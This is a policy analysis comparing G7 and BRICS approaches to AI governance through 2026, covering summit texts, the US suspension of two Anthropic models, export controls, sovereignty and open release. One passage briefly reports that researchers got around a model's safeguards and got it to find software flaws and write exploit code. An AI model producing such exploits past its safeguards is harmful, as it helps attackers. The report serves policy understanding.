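At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, G7 leaders treated AI mainly as a source of prosperity. They launched a competition to bring AI into public services and a network of government experts to support it. They also adopted a plan to help small businesses get computing power, skills and staff, and promised to work on AI's energy needs and on access for developing countries. They presented the Hiroshima AI Process mainly as a way to increase businesses' and consumers' trust in AI. Their statement mentioned national security and "negative externalities", but not the misuse of frontier models or the loss of human control.

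When the G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, they recognised that malicious actors could use AI in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They praised the revised Hiroshima questionnaire and planned talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They found it harder to agree on data centres. The United States objected to language on AI's environmental impact, and the final text discusses energy only in terms of consumption, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

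Less than three weeks later, the leaders met at Evian. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. In the *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including for productivity and jobs as well as finance, with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practices in light of recent frontier models, but set no deadline for either request.

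The G7 leaders' support at Evian for impartial evaluations and "common standards" concerns AI's effect on minors' safety. It comes from their call for a safer internet for children, but *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes it as though it applied to AI models in general. The leaders did not agree on a common way to test whether a model could help someone break into a bank.

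The call has unusually broad support, since Brazil, Egypt and India backed it along with the whole G7. According to Chatham House, France split the summit's conclusions into nine declarations so that guests could choose which to support. Egypt also supported the growth statement, but Brazil and India did not. AI was probably not their reason, because the statement also criticises "non-market policies and practices", a common G7 complaint about China.

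On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), it was only the second time that G7 leaders had met business leaders in a formal summit session. Amodei and Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported this, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

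President Macron announced a looser version of the idea that day, a "platform" on which several democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Ministers were to finalise it in September. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When the digital ministers met online on 20 October, four months after Evian, they were still discussing what to create, and the chair's statement left a high-level expert group as one option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

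### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The leaders at Evian had a more immediate problem. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for finding and fixing flaws in their own systems. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos before the US government intervened.

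Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June it sent Anthropic an order to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

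The order was the first in which the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself, rather than its code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had previously advised companies that remote access to software was not one. One of the order's two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the technology, but it covered all foreigners, including citizens of the other G7 states. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

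Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the company is right, the government took Fable away from its allies without keeping the ability from anyone.

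The government backed down in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The Commerce Department can restrict access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026).

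### What became of the "trusted partners" scheme

Representatives of several countries raised the suspension with Lutnick at the summit's opening dinner on 15 June. They discussed letting "trusted partners" outside the United States use the restricted models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. Choosing countries would let them plan on having access, which companies might otherwise gain or lose without their governments having any say.

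The scheme seems never to have become a formal G7 arrangement. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the same phrase, but applied it to American organisations. The scheme became less urgent once the government lifted the controls four days later.

On 1 July, the European Commission still hoped to gain access to Mythos through talks with Anthropic and was using a specialised OpenAI model in the meantime. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile, but said many allies would welcome the reversal because the models help to defend computer systems.

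### American control and allied sovereignty

The other G7 governments did not object to restricting dangerous models. Macron wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). She also argued that both sides gain when the EU uses the best models. But the allies disputed Washington's right to decide alone, without warning, who could use a model that their hospitals and power companies might depend on.

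Trump saw it differently, telling Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way. A Commission spokesperson replied, in effect, that Europe would discuss access to models but would not negotiate over its laws. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help shape the controls rather than have them imposed. His country is in BRICS, but his complaint was close to Europe's. Governments in both groups could probably agree to ask for notice and consultation before a supplier country cuts off access.

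The members also disagree about how to regulate developers. The EU regulates them by law, although it has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that invites American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release and rules out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, his administration required Anthropic to get a licence. Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed for a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

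Allied governments have responded by both moving closer to the United States and trying to depend on it less. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, in late June. The Commission was also planning large European computing sites. Bitter doesn't predict whether both policies can last. Europe's small share of the world's compute suggests that its own models will serve mainly as a fallback for some time. If the effort to depend less on the United States succeeds, more countries will have frontier developers, and a safety agreement will need more signatories.

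### A small group without China

Kirton argues for working through the G7 because its leaders share an interest in protecting their countries' networks and children, and because companies would rather follow one set of rules than eight. Kirton also argues that the G7 has a good record on AI, with members keeping 74% of their promises by the G7 Research Group's count. A small group of governments that already work together can also exchange sensitive information, such as an unrepaired flaw in banking software, that they would not give to a forum of 193 states.

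But Kirton says the interests that unite the G7 also include stopping China from winning the AI race. This makes the group a poor place to negotiate restraint with China. Bitter observes that the arrangement taking shape at Evian "excludes China altogether" and that its claim to universal legitimacy is unresolved. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants feared that Pax Silica and China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would together harden the division into two camps.

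Inviting guests only partly answers the objection, because the G7 still chose who came to Evian. Brazil, Egypt and India took part in the preparations. According to Chatham House, France invited Kenya instead of South Africa after Trump threatened to stay away if South Africa attended.

The G7 can talk to China when it wants to. On 11 June, four days before the summit, France held a video call with the members, their guests and China to discuss imbalances in the world economy. Macron said this was the first such meeting in over 20 years. The G7 could hold a similar call on AI accidents or cyberattacks without making China a member.

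The G7 could develop better ways of testing models without China and publish them for others to use, but a lasting limit on training would need China's participation. The testing work also depends heavily on the United States, since most of the models worth testing are American. The United States will chair the G7 from January 2027, which will give it the most say over whether the proposed expert group meets.

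## What BRICS has agreed, and where its members differ

BRICS leaders adopted their fullest statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They want the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and every country to have the right to use and develop the technology. They wrote much less about preventing serious harm. The members buy AI from different suppliers, regulate it differently and, in some cases, distrust one another. BRICS is therefore better placed to argue for shared positions inside larger forums than to negotiate an agreement with the G7.

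### From a study group to the Kazan summit

BRICS governments announced an AI study group in 2023. It belongs to the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, and its mandate comes from two meetings of the members' communications ministers. According to Jiang, it does joint research on AI technologies, algorithms, standards and uses, a list that does not include dangerous capabilities or accidents.

At their October 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia, the BRICS leaders included AI in their general declaration. According to Jiang's summary, they saw AI as a source of new opportunities for economic and social development, supported a key role for the UN in governing it, and called for more dialogue and for practical cooperation through the institute. Russia also proposed a data framework to give the Global South (a loose name for developing countries) an equal voice in the rules for moving data across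 borders.

Meanwhile, China was setting up BRICS institutions at home. It launched the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center in July 2024. In January 2025, the centre opened a platform in Shanghai for matching companies, transferring technology and training staff. Another centre, in Xiamen, runs courses in digital skills and manufacturing and has its own scholarship. Other members probably get more practical use from these centres than from the declarations, but the technology they offer is likely to be mostly Chinese.

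### What the leaders asked for in Rio

Brazil held the chair in 2025, and on 6 July the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI with 21 guidelines. According to D'Auria, the partner countries Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba also endorsed it. Sun (2025) welcomed the statement in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

The leaders want the UN to have the main role in AI governance, and they promised to help put two UN bodies into operation, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. They want governments to avoid fragmented and duplicated efforts "at all costs", although they accept that regional bodies and forums that include companies and civil society can complement the UN's work. Taken literally, the call to avoid fragmentation and duplication counts against the G7's Hiroshima process.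 It is also hard to reconcile with China's own proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

On access to technology, the BRICS states went beyond the general right to benefit from AI. They asked for cooperation on "critical components", which presumably include chips, for fewer barriers to research funding, and for development banks to help close gaps in infrastructure. But they did not say which components anyone should supply, to whom, or who would pay, and they did not mention export controls by name.

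The leaders want developing countries to have fair and secure access to good datasets, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. They also want AI companies to pay fairly for copyrighted material. These aims could conflict, because paying for training data would be much harder for a small developer in Ethiopia than for Google.

*BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), a report for Brazil's public news agency, leads with the leaders' support for open-source AI, which anyone can download, use and modify. Their two main reasons were that open models help countries build up their own research and that outsiders can inspect them for faults. The leaders particularly encouraged specialised models that need few resources. The position suits members that cannot afford to train a frontier model, as well as China, whose developers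 publish many of their models.

BRICS members want public authorities, standards bodies and specialised UN agencies to help write technical standards, and they don't want those standards to shut out smaller companies or developing economies. This worry is reasonable because a fixed testing fee takes a larger share of a start-up's income than of Microsoft's. But almost any serious safety test is expensive, so a government could also use the guideline against shutting out smaller companies to oppose one.

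Only one of the 21 guidelines is mainly about safety. In it, the leaders acknowledge immediate and long-term risks and ask developers to design systems to help detect and prevent misuse, such as fraud and computer attacks. Other guidelines call for human oversight, independent audits for bias, and tools to flag false information. Another covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The leaders want developers to research AGI ethically and deploy it responsibly. They warn that a few actors might control it, which would increase inequality and make other countries dependent on those actors.

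### What the Rio statement leaves out

The leaders did not ask developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or governments to tell one another about accidents. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons. They insisted that humans keep "ultimate authority" over AI, which bears on loss of control, but proposed no way to test whether a particular model would remain under that authority.

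The guidelines also set no deadlines or budget and give no one the job of checking progress. Four of them, including the one on safety, apply only in line with national policies or priorities. The safety guideline also allows for "security considerations", so a government that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model could keep the flaw secret and still comply.

The statement applies only to non-military uses of AI. This excludes more than weapons, because an army's hackers can use the same model that finds flaws in a bank's network. The leaders mentioned fundamental rights and privacy, but did not use the phrase "human rights" or refer to surveillance.

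The request for open models is hard to reconcile with the request to prevent misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attempted crimes and block the user. If it publishes the model, users can run copies that the company can neither monitor nor recall, and can try to remove the safeguards. One solution would be to publish a model only if tests showed that it lacked certain dangerous abilities. BRICS governments could support that without abandoning open source, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

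The G7 leaders had left out the same subjects at Kananaskis three weeks earlier, so these gaps are not good evidence that BRICS cared less about frontier safety than the G7 did at the time. However, the G7 already had the Hiroshima code and its reporting system, and the Rio statement has no equivalent.

### The New Delhi texts of 2026

India took over the BRICS chair in January 2026. Diplomatist's *India's BRICS Presidency 2026* (2026) argued that India was uniquely placed to shape a BRICS framework for AI that put development first and respected differences between societies. The article presented such a framework as a way to rebalance global digital power.

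The foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May but could not agree on a joint declaration. India instead issued a chair's statement, which recorded that "some members" had different views on the Middle East, according to Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026). AI was less contentious. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reports that the ministers stressed AI's potential for economic growth and the need to cooperate to make AI resources more accessible.

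The promise NDTV reported, to carry out the joint statement on AI governance, comes from this chair's document, so it is weaker than a promise in a declaration adopted by all the members. It would be hard to enforce politically in any case, because the Rio guidelines contain so few specific tasks that it would be hard to show a government had failed to do them.

The leaders did better in September, when they adopted the New Delhi Declaration by consensus, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). In *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese state agency Xinhua that the leaders saw "immense opportunities" in AI for economic growth and sustainable development. The foreign ministers had made the same point in May, and the leaders had made a similar one at Kazan two years earlier. Zhang's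 article doesn't mention AI safety, but it is a short summary of a long declaration, so the leaders may still have addressed the subject.

The opening paragraphs of the declaration, published in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), reaffirm the UN's central role in the international system. The leaders also want the UN and other international organisations to employ more people from developing countries, including in senior posts. That could affect who runs the UN's new AI bodies and who decides which risks they study. Zhang adds that the leaders deplored the deliberate withholding of contributions owed to international institutions. This matters for AI because a UN body without money cannot do much testing or training.

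Other BRICS bodies have also focused on access to AI. In October, representatives of members' parliaments backed fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). In a joint statement, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) complained that AI capability remained concentrated in "a few countries and firms". China is one of those countries, so the complaint also applies within BRICS.

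### Different laws and different suppliers

Jiang gives the most detailed account of how the members differ. The report presents a Chinese university's view and was prepared for a forum at China's World AI Conference in July 2026. Jiang blames some of the group's difficulties on "suppression" by Western countries, but six of the eight problems listed are differences among the members in AI capabilities, strategic aims, laws, dependence on Western technology, attitudes to the UN and ideas of sovereignty. The university wants BRICS to cooperate more, so it has little reason to exaggerate these divisions, which makes this part of the report more credible.

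The examples that Jiang gives show how differently the members are placed:

| Member | Foreign technology and partners | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| India | Nvidia chips; joint laboratories with Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Data protection law of 2023; AI governance guidelines |
| Brazil | Training with Microsoft and IBM; a Chinese company's storage-chip plant | Data protection law; a supervised scheme for trying out AI |
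| Indonesia | Data centres with Microsoft and Alibaba | Data protection law of 2022; a circular on AI ethics |
| Russia | Limited by sanctions | Citizens' data must first be stored in Russia |
| Iran | Limited by sanctions | Critical data must stay in Iran |
| China | Limited by American controls on advanced chips | Specific rules for recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content |

The Gulf states also rely on American chips, which they obtain through deals with Washington. Jiang describes the members' general strategy as "autonomous control plus open cooperation", meaning they build what they can at home and find foreign partners for the rest. The members all want sovereignty over AI, but they want it to protect themselves from different risks. India and Brazil can reduce their risk by having several suppliers, whereas Russia and Iran have to plan for having no Western supplier.

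The differences in law would complicate even a modest joint project. Suppose hospitals in Russia, India and South Africa wanted to train a diagnostic model on their patients' records. As Jiang describes the rules, the Russian hospital would need a regulator's approval to send the data abroad. The Indian hospital would have to assess the project's impact and keep audit records before training began. In South Africa, patients would have to give explicit consent. The hospitals could avoid part of the problem by keeping the records in each country and testing a finished model there, but they would not have the shared dataset that the Rio statement encourages.

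The members agree more about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have adopted rules on them, and Saudi Arabia has guidelines. In Rio, the leaders warned that deepfakes could incite unrest and weaken trust in public institutions. The members could probably agree on technical methods for labelling deepfakes. Agreeing on which ones to remove would be harder, because a government that tolerates little criticism may call political satire a threat to public order.

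Jiang's survey of national rules largely leaves out frontier safety. Jiang sorts the rules into data protection, ethics, and standards for algorithms and applications, with no category for testing models for dangerous abilities. Brazil and South Africa have entries only under data protection, and Ethiopia and Iran do not appear in the table. These categories may hide some relevant work. Brazil, for example, introduced a rule in 2024 that, by Jiang's account, requires immediate reports of high-risk AI incidents such as data breaches. That rule would be a useful starting point if BRICS wanted a common system for reporting incidents.

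### Mistrust between India and China

Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on the countries' disputed border in 2020. Soon afterwards, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, citing threats to its security. Given those concerns, India is unlikely to let a Chinese model run its power grid or a Chinese laboratory certify its AI systems.

The two countries also want different things from BRICS. India works closely with American technology companies and, as DW reported before the New Delhi summit, has tried to keep the group from turning against the West. Diplomatist argues that BRICS should have more influence over AI rules, but with India shaping them. China has more to offer the other members in practice, through its companies and its centres in Shanghai and Xiamen. If these became the main channel for BRICS cooperation on AI, India would be helping its rival set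 the technical standards everyone else used.

Despite this rivalry, both countries accepted the Rio statement, and in New Delhi the leaders declared their full support for China's chairmanship in 2027. They can easily agree that developing countries should have more access to AI, because this doesn't require them to trust each other. Sharing details of unrepaired software flaws would be much harder, since each would worry that the other might exploit them. India might well prefer to share such information with the United Kingdom or Japan.

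### Sanctions on Russia and Iran

The United States and the EU restrict sales of advanced chips to Russia and Iran. American export rules can also apply when a foreign buyer resells a chip, so an Indian or Emirati company that passed its Nvidia processors on to Iran would risk its own supply. Members that depend on American technology therefore cannot offer Russia and Iran much of the access that all BRICS members called for in Rio. China is freer to do so, but it doesn't have enough advanced chips for its own developers.

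Sanctions have also encouraged Iran to close off its systems. According to Jiang, Iran built a national network to keep important data inside the country, and a 2022 law treats data as a "national strategic asset". This makes Iran less vulnerable to being cut off, but would also make it harder for outsiders to check what Iranian organisations do with AI.

The sanctions would complicate any general bargain in which the G7 offered access to technology in return for safety commitments. The G7 might offer computing time to Brazil or Indonesia, but it would not offer the same to Russia or Iran while the sanctions remained. Because BRICS decides by consensus, either country could then stop the group from endorsing the bargain. The G7 could avoid this by making offers to individual countries, but then it would no longer be negotiating with BRICS as a group.

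### China and the other ten members

Brazil's national AI plan for 2024 to 2028 has about $4 billion in funding and India's AI programme about $1.25 billion, according to Jiang. Together, that is less than the estimated cost of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. China also has a wide lead in models, since other BRICS members hardly appear in Stanford HAI's count of notable ones.

Most members are therefore mainly users of AI. Ethiopia's AI institute feeds satellite and drone images into models that predict harvests and spot crop diseases. Egypt wants to create more than 250 AI start-ups by 2030. For a ministry of agriculture, the most likely AI safety problem is a forecast that is wrong for local soils, or a foreign supplier withdrawing its service during the planting season. The ministry has little reason to have its few experts decide how large a training run should be.

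China's position is almost the reverse. A limit on frontier training would restrict Chinese companies but have almost no direct effect on the other ten members. China is unlikely to let those ten help decide how far it should restrict its training, and would probably prefer to agree on a limit with the United States. The other members might also object, because a limit could preserve the American and Chinese lead. They would be more likely to accept one that came with access to the best existing models. In Rio they had already warned against a few actors controlling AGI.

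The gap gives the members something to trade with each other. China can offer models, training and perhaps some computing power, and the other members can support its positions at the UN. But the other members also have alternatives to China. Indonesia works with both Microsoft and Alibaba, so it can turn down a Chinese offer that comes with too many political conditions.

### A negotiating group, a caucus or a common position

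A negotiation between the G7 and BRICS over limits on training frontier models looks very unlikely. BRICS has no one with the authority to make concessions on its members' behalf, and it cannot be confident that the members would honour them. Its chair changes every year and cannot commit the other governments. Even Jiang, who wants BRICS to act together to offset the rich countries' influence, writes that it lacks joint platforms and communication channels. Even if BRICS could negotiate as a group, nearly all the concessions on frontier models would have to come from China.

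BRICS is clearly able to state a common position, and its position on the role of the UN and access to technology has stayed much the same since Kazan. It could also act as a caucus, whose members agree on what they want before a larger meeting and then support one another there. The leaders promised something close to this in Rio, where they pledged to seek a common position and coordinate in "relevant international fora".

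A caucus suits a group with these divisions because members don't have to share secrets or restrain their own companies. Before a UN meeting, for instance, Brazil might draft a proposal to train AI testers from developing countries, and India and South Africa might improve it. China could help pay for the training. If Russia or Iran objected, the others could still put the proposal forward in their own names.

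The importing countries may not need BRICS for this. Developing countries already have a much larger caucus at the UN, the Group of 77, which includes most BRICS members and usually works with China. But BRICS is small enough to agree on details, and one of its members, China, builds models close to the frontier. These advantages would be most useful if the importing countries asked for something China could grant, such as prompt warnings when a Chinese developer finds a serious fault in a model they use. China could put that request on the agenda when it takes the chair in January 2027. If it agreed to provide the warnings, the other members would have a stronger case for asking American companies to do the same.

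## Where the positions of the two groups conflict

The G7 and BRICS differ most clearly over who should write the rules for AI. BRICS leaders want the UN to have the main role, while G7 governments usually work on rules in smaller groups first. On other issues, important members of each group often side with members of the other.

The last column of the table gives the kind of conflict. In a conflict over ends, governments want different outcomes. In a conflict over means, they want roughly the same outcome but disagree about how to achieve it. In a conflict over wording, they could accept much of each other's policy if it were described in different terms.

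| Issue | Usual G7 position | Usual BRICS position | Main exceptions | Conflict over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Small groups of capable states first | The UN | Germany and Canada want a global oversight body | Means, but ends for the United States |
| Safety or development first | Security of frontier models | Access and growth | The United States puts opportunity first; India wants safety built in | Mostly wording |
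| Human rights | Rights limit how states may use AI | National law decides | Brazil and South Africa have rights-based laws | Ends |
| National sovereignty | Trusted suppliers, with some capacity at home | Control at home, with foreign partners | Russia and Iran have few partners to choose from | Means |
| Open release of models | Support, but control over the most capable models | Strong support | Some Chinese developers are becoming less open | Means |
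| Who pays for capacity building | Loans and private investment | Development banks and fewer barriers to technology | China also promotes its own technology | Means |

### The American, Chinese and European doctrines

The US government rejects any global authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, explained why in New Delhi in February (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI rules should be local because they have to suit particular people, and that centralisation makes tyranny more likely. He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. Axios (2025) reported that he had told the UN something similar in September 2025.

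The case for local rules is strong when a school system is deciding how pupils may use a chatbot, but much weaker for harm that crosses borders, because local rules in the victim's country cannot prevent it.

The United States continued to oppose new global bodies in 2026, despite growing pressure. By early September, Washington was planning to press G20 members not to create any (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Later that month, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body without the United States (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" at the UN as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way there to ask for it (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios then told the Security Council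 that there were no grounds for pausing the technology or restricting it through new global structures (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in opposing ground rules.

Washington did become more willing to talk to China. On 26 September the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military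 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The shift was limited. On the day of the September announcement, Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was so far ahead (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Within a week he announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies instead (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). These positions are fairly consistent, because a bilateral understanding gives other countries no vote and Washington can leave it easily.

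China first set out its doctrine in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 20 October 2023. As Jiang summarises it, the initiative is based on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit. In it, China calls for ways to assess AI's risks and regulate AI accordingly, a greater voice for developing countries, and a role for the UN framework. China has since published further texts, including a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a governance action plan in 2025. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

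American critics see this diplomacy as a bid for advantage. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) call it an "offensive" in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. According to Just Security, China's image as a champion of multilateralism took shape in direct opposition to American export controls. China does have an interest in working through the UN, because it can count on many developing countries there and would be outnumbered in a group that Washington chose. That self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. A better reason for caution is that China gives up little by supporting oversight while the United States refuses it, and has not yet had to decide whether inspectors could enter a data centre such as Horinger.

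The EU can spread its law without negotiating, because many companies that want access to its market also apply its rules elsewhere. Jiang complains that BRICS governments must therefore weigh foreign compliance requirements against domestic needs when they write their own AI rules. The EU can reply that it regulates only what companies sell to Europeans, as any government may. Roberts and colleagues call the resulting influence "arguably incidental", but BRICS governments have reason to object even if it is unintended, because it affects people who have no vote in the EU.

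### Who should write the rules

The case for the UN is that AI affects every country, and governments are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. A small group may also overlook harms that its members don't experience, such as AI systems' poor performance in African languages.

The case for a small group is that few states can build or regulate advanced AI. Roberts and colleagues suggest that, legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. A small group would also include fewer governments with a reason to delay.

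For most governments, this is a conflict over means. Germany and Canada, both G7 members, want a global body, while BRICS members use other forums as well as the UN. According to Jiang, South Africa and Ethiopia work largely through the African Union, Indonesia works through ASEAN, and Russia prefers BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China. It is easy to imagine a compromise in which a few capable states develop a test and a UN body decides how others can use it.

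The US government would probably accept the first half of that compromise but reject the second half if the UN body had any authority. It objects to international control itself, so moving the negotiations to another forum would not resolve its objection.

### Safety or development first

During consultations for the UN's dialogue on AI, governments ranked capacity building first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The governments' ranking is not surprising, since most of the world's governments represent developing countries. A health ministry with too few doctors can use a decent diagnostic model now, and its patients suffer if it waits for richer countries to resolve their concerns about frontier AI.

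Some harms from AI are very hard to reverse, and poor countries are often the least able to defend themselves. A hospital without security staff will recover more slowly from an AI-assisted cyberattack than a large American bank would. Development also depends on safety in everyday uses of AI, since a crop forecast that is often wrong wastes the money spent on it.

The two groups disagree less than their slogans suggest. At the Evian summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for "safe-by-design" AI, common testing frameworks, and benefits for the whole Global South. He cited civil aviation and shipping as areas where global rules have succeeded, according to the Embassy of India in Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026). Kratsios, who represents a G7 government, had argued against putting safety first by pointing to the needs of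 developing countries.

A conflict arises when a safety rule delays access to a model. If a government holds back a model for six months because the model is good at finding software flaws, attackers cannot use it, but neither can an Indian power company that wants to repair its own systems. Modi made a similar point when he asked for access to frontier models for cybersecurity. Giving defenders early access would reduce the conflict, although someone would have to decide which defenders to trust.

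### Human rights and political control

An AI system can pass every test for malfunction and still help police identify peaceful protesters. Governments that care about this have good reason to set conditions before supplying such systems or the training to run them. An agreement that ignored political uses could make repression easier.

The opposing argument is that an agreement on catastrophic risks must include China, whatever its record on rights. A Chinese model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten people in democracies too. Governments outside the G7 also suspect that rich countries apply rights conditions strictly to their rivals but leniently to their suppliers.

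The two groups disagree about goals. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* points out that China uses "sovereignty" to defend state control. The EU restricts facial recognition, while China tolerates ethnic recognition. These policies reflect different views of what a state may do to its citizens, and better wording will not reconcile them.

The G7 members also disagree about what rights mean. Kratsios emphasised preventing censorship and listed "equity" among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that he said lead to bureaucracy. European governments put more weight on privacy and discrimination. A narrow agreement on dangerous AI capabilities could leave these disputes aside, but a broad programme for sharing technology could not avoid them for long.

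### National sovereignty

Everyone in this debate claims to support sovereignty. Kratsios defined it as owning and using the best technology to benefit one's people, and considered complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as an alternative to controlling the whole supply chain (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

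BRICS members emphasise different aspects of sovereignty. In Jiang's account, India wants its own computing platforms and Russia wants domestic chips and models. South Africa treats citizens' right to take part in decisions about data as part of sovereignty, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates link sovereignty to their energy supplies.

The American argument is sensible but incomplete. Even the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for chips, and a small country that tried to build everything itself would get worse technology at a higher price. But a buyer is vulnerable if the supplier's government can withdraw the product. Kratsios had said of American AI infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a country can own a data centre and still lose access to the model it uses.

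Most governments want to avoid being cut off from AI, and they disagree mainly about how to do so. Advance notice of suspensions would help them, but not people whose own government uses "sovereignty" to justify controlling what they read.

### Open release of models

Open release gives importing countries a stronger guarantee of access than any diplomatic promise, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it. However, the developer also cannot withdraw the model from criminals who have downloaded it.

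The two groups disagree less about open models than one might expect. Kratsios praised American open-source models because countries can adapt them locally, and BRICS leaders support open AI for the same reason. Some participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that open models had done more for capacity building than China's diplomatic commitments. But they also noticed that Chinese developers were becoming less open under commercial pressure and releasing models in stages.

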